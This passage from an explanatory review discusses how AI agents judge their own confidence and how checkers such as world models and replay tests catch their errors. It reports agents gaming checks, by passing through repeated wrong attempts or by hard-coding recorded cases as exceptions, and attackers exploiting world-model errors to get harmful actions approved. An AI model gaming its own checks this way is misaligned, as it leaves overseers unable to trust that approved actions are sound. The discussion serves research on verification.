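Tests of large language models have had similar results. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that large models could often estimate whether they knew the answer to a question, but that these estimates were less well calibrated on new kinds of task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut asked models to predict their own success. All the models were overconfident, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. On tasks with many steps, several became more overconfident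 as they went along. Only some models became less overconfident after failing. Newer models may do better.

The handover system in Lai and colleagues' comparison helps only if the fast model is less confident when it is wrong. On ALFWorld the system did nearly as well as the language model alone, but on TextCraft it did far worse than either model did by itself. Lai and colleagues suggest that low confidence may fail to flag harmful choices. JevRSI has a similar gap. It reviews its written advice only after low-confidence choices, so a confident mistake triggers a revision only if it also contradicts a prediction of the world model.

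### When the checker is wrong

One objection to all these designs is that whatever looks for errors can make errors too. This is especially serious when an agent relies on a world model to approve its actions. In *False Prophets*, Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) found that attackers can exploit a world model's errors to get harmful actions approved. They argue that some of these errors are unavoidable in any approximate model.

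One reply is that a checker doesn't have to be perfect if its mistakes differ from the model's. Suppose 10% of an agent's programs contain a serious error. A check that catches 70% of these errors leaves 3% of programs wrong but approved. If the checker misses most of the errors the model makes, and catches 10% of them, that figure is 9%. Memento 3's two checks differ in this respect. The replay is an exact comparison by an ordinary program, whereas the same language model that wrote the code and the rulebook judges whether they match.

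Repeated attempts weaken any check. If a wrong program has a 5% chance of passing and the agent tries 20 unrelated wrong programs, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. In effect, the agent is searching for errors in the checker, much as a planner searches for errors in its model. A program is unlikely to pass an exact replay check by luck, but it can pass by treating each recorded case as a special exception. This is one reason Rodionov and Zhao and colleagues also ask for simple programs.

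In these systems, the final test of a model is what actually happens. Memento 3 stops its plan at the first wrong prediction, regardless of the results of its earlier checks. The checker can be fallible as long as the system records the result accurately and lets that record override the model. Adding a second checker to check the first wouldn't solve the problem, because the second would need checking too.

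That reply works well in games, where a wrong prediction usually wastes a few actions and the agent can restart the level. It doesn't help the parcel robot at the closed bridge, which would discover its mistake by crossing. An agent that can't safely learn by making a mistake has to allow for it beforehand, either by avoiding situations its data don't cover or by predicting how its own model is likely to go wrong.
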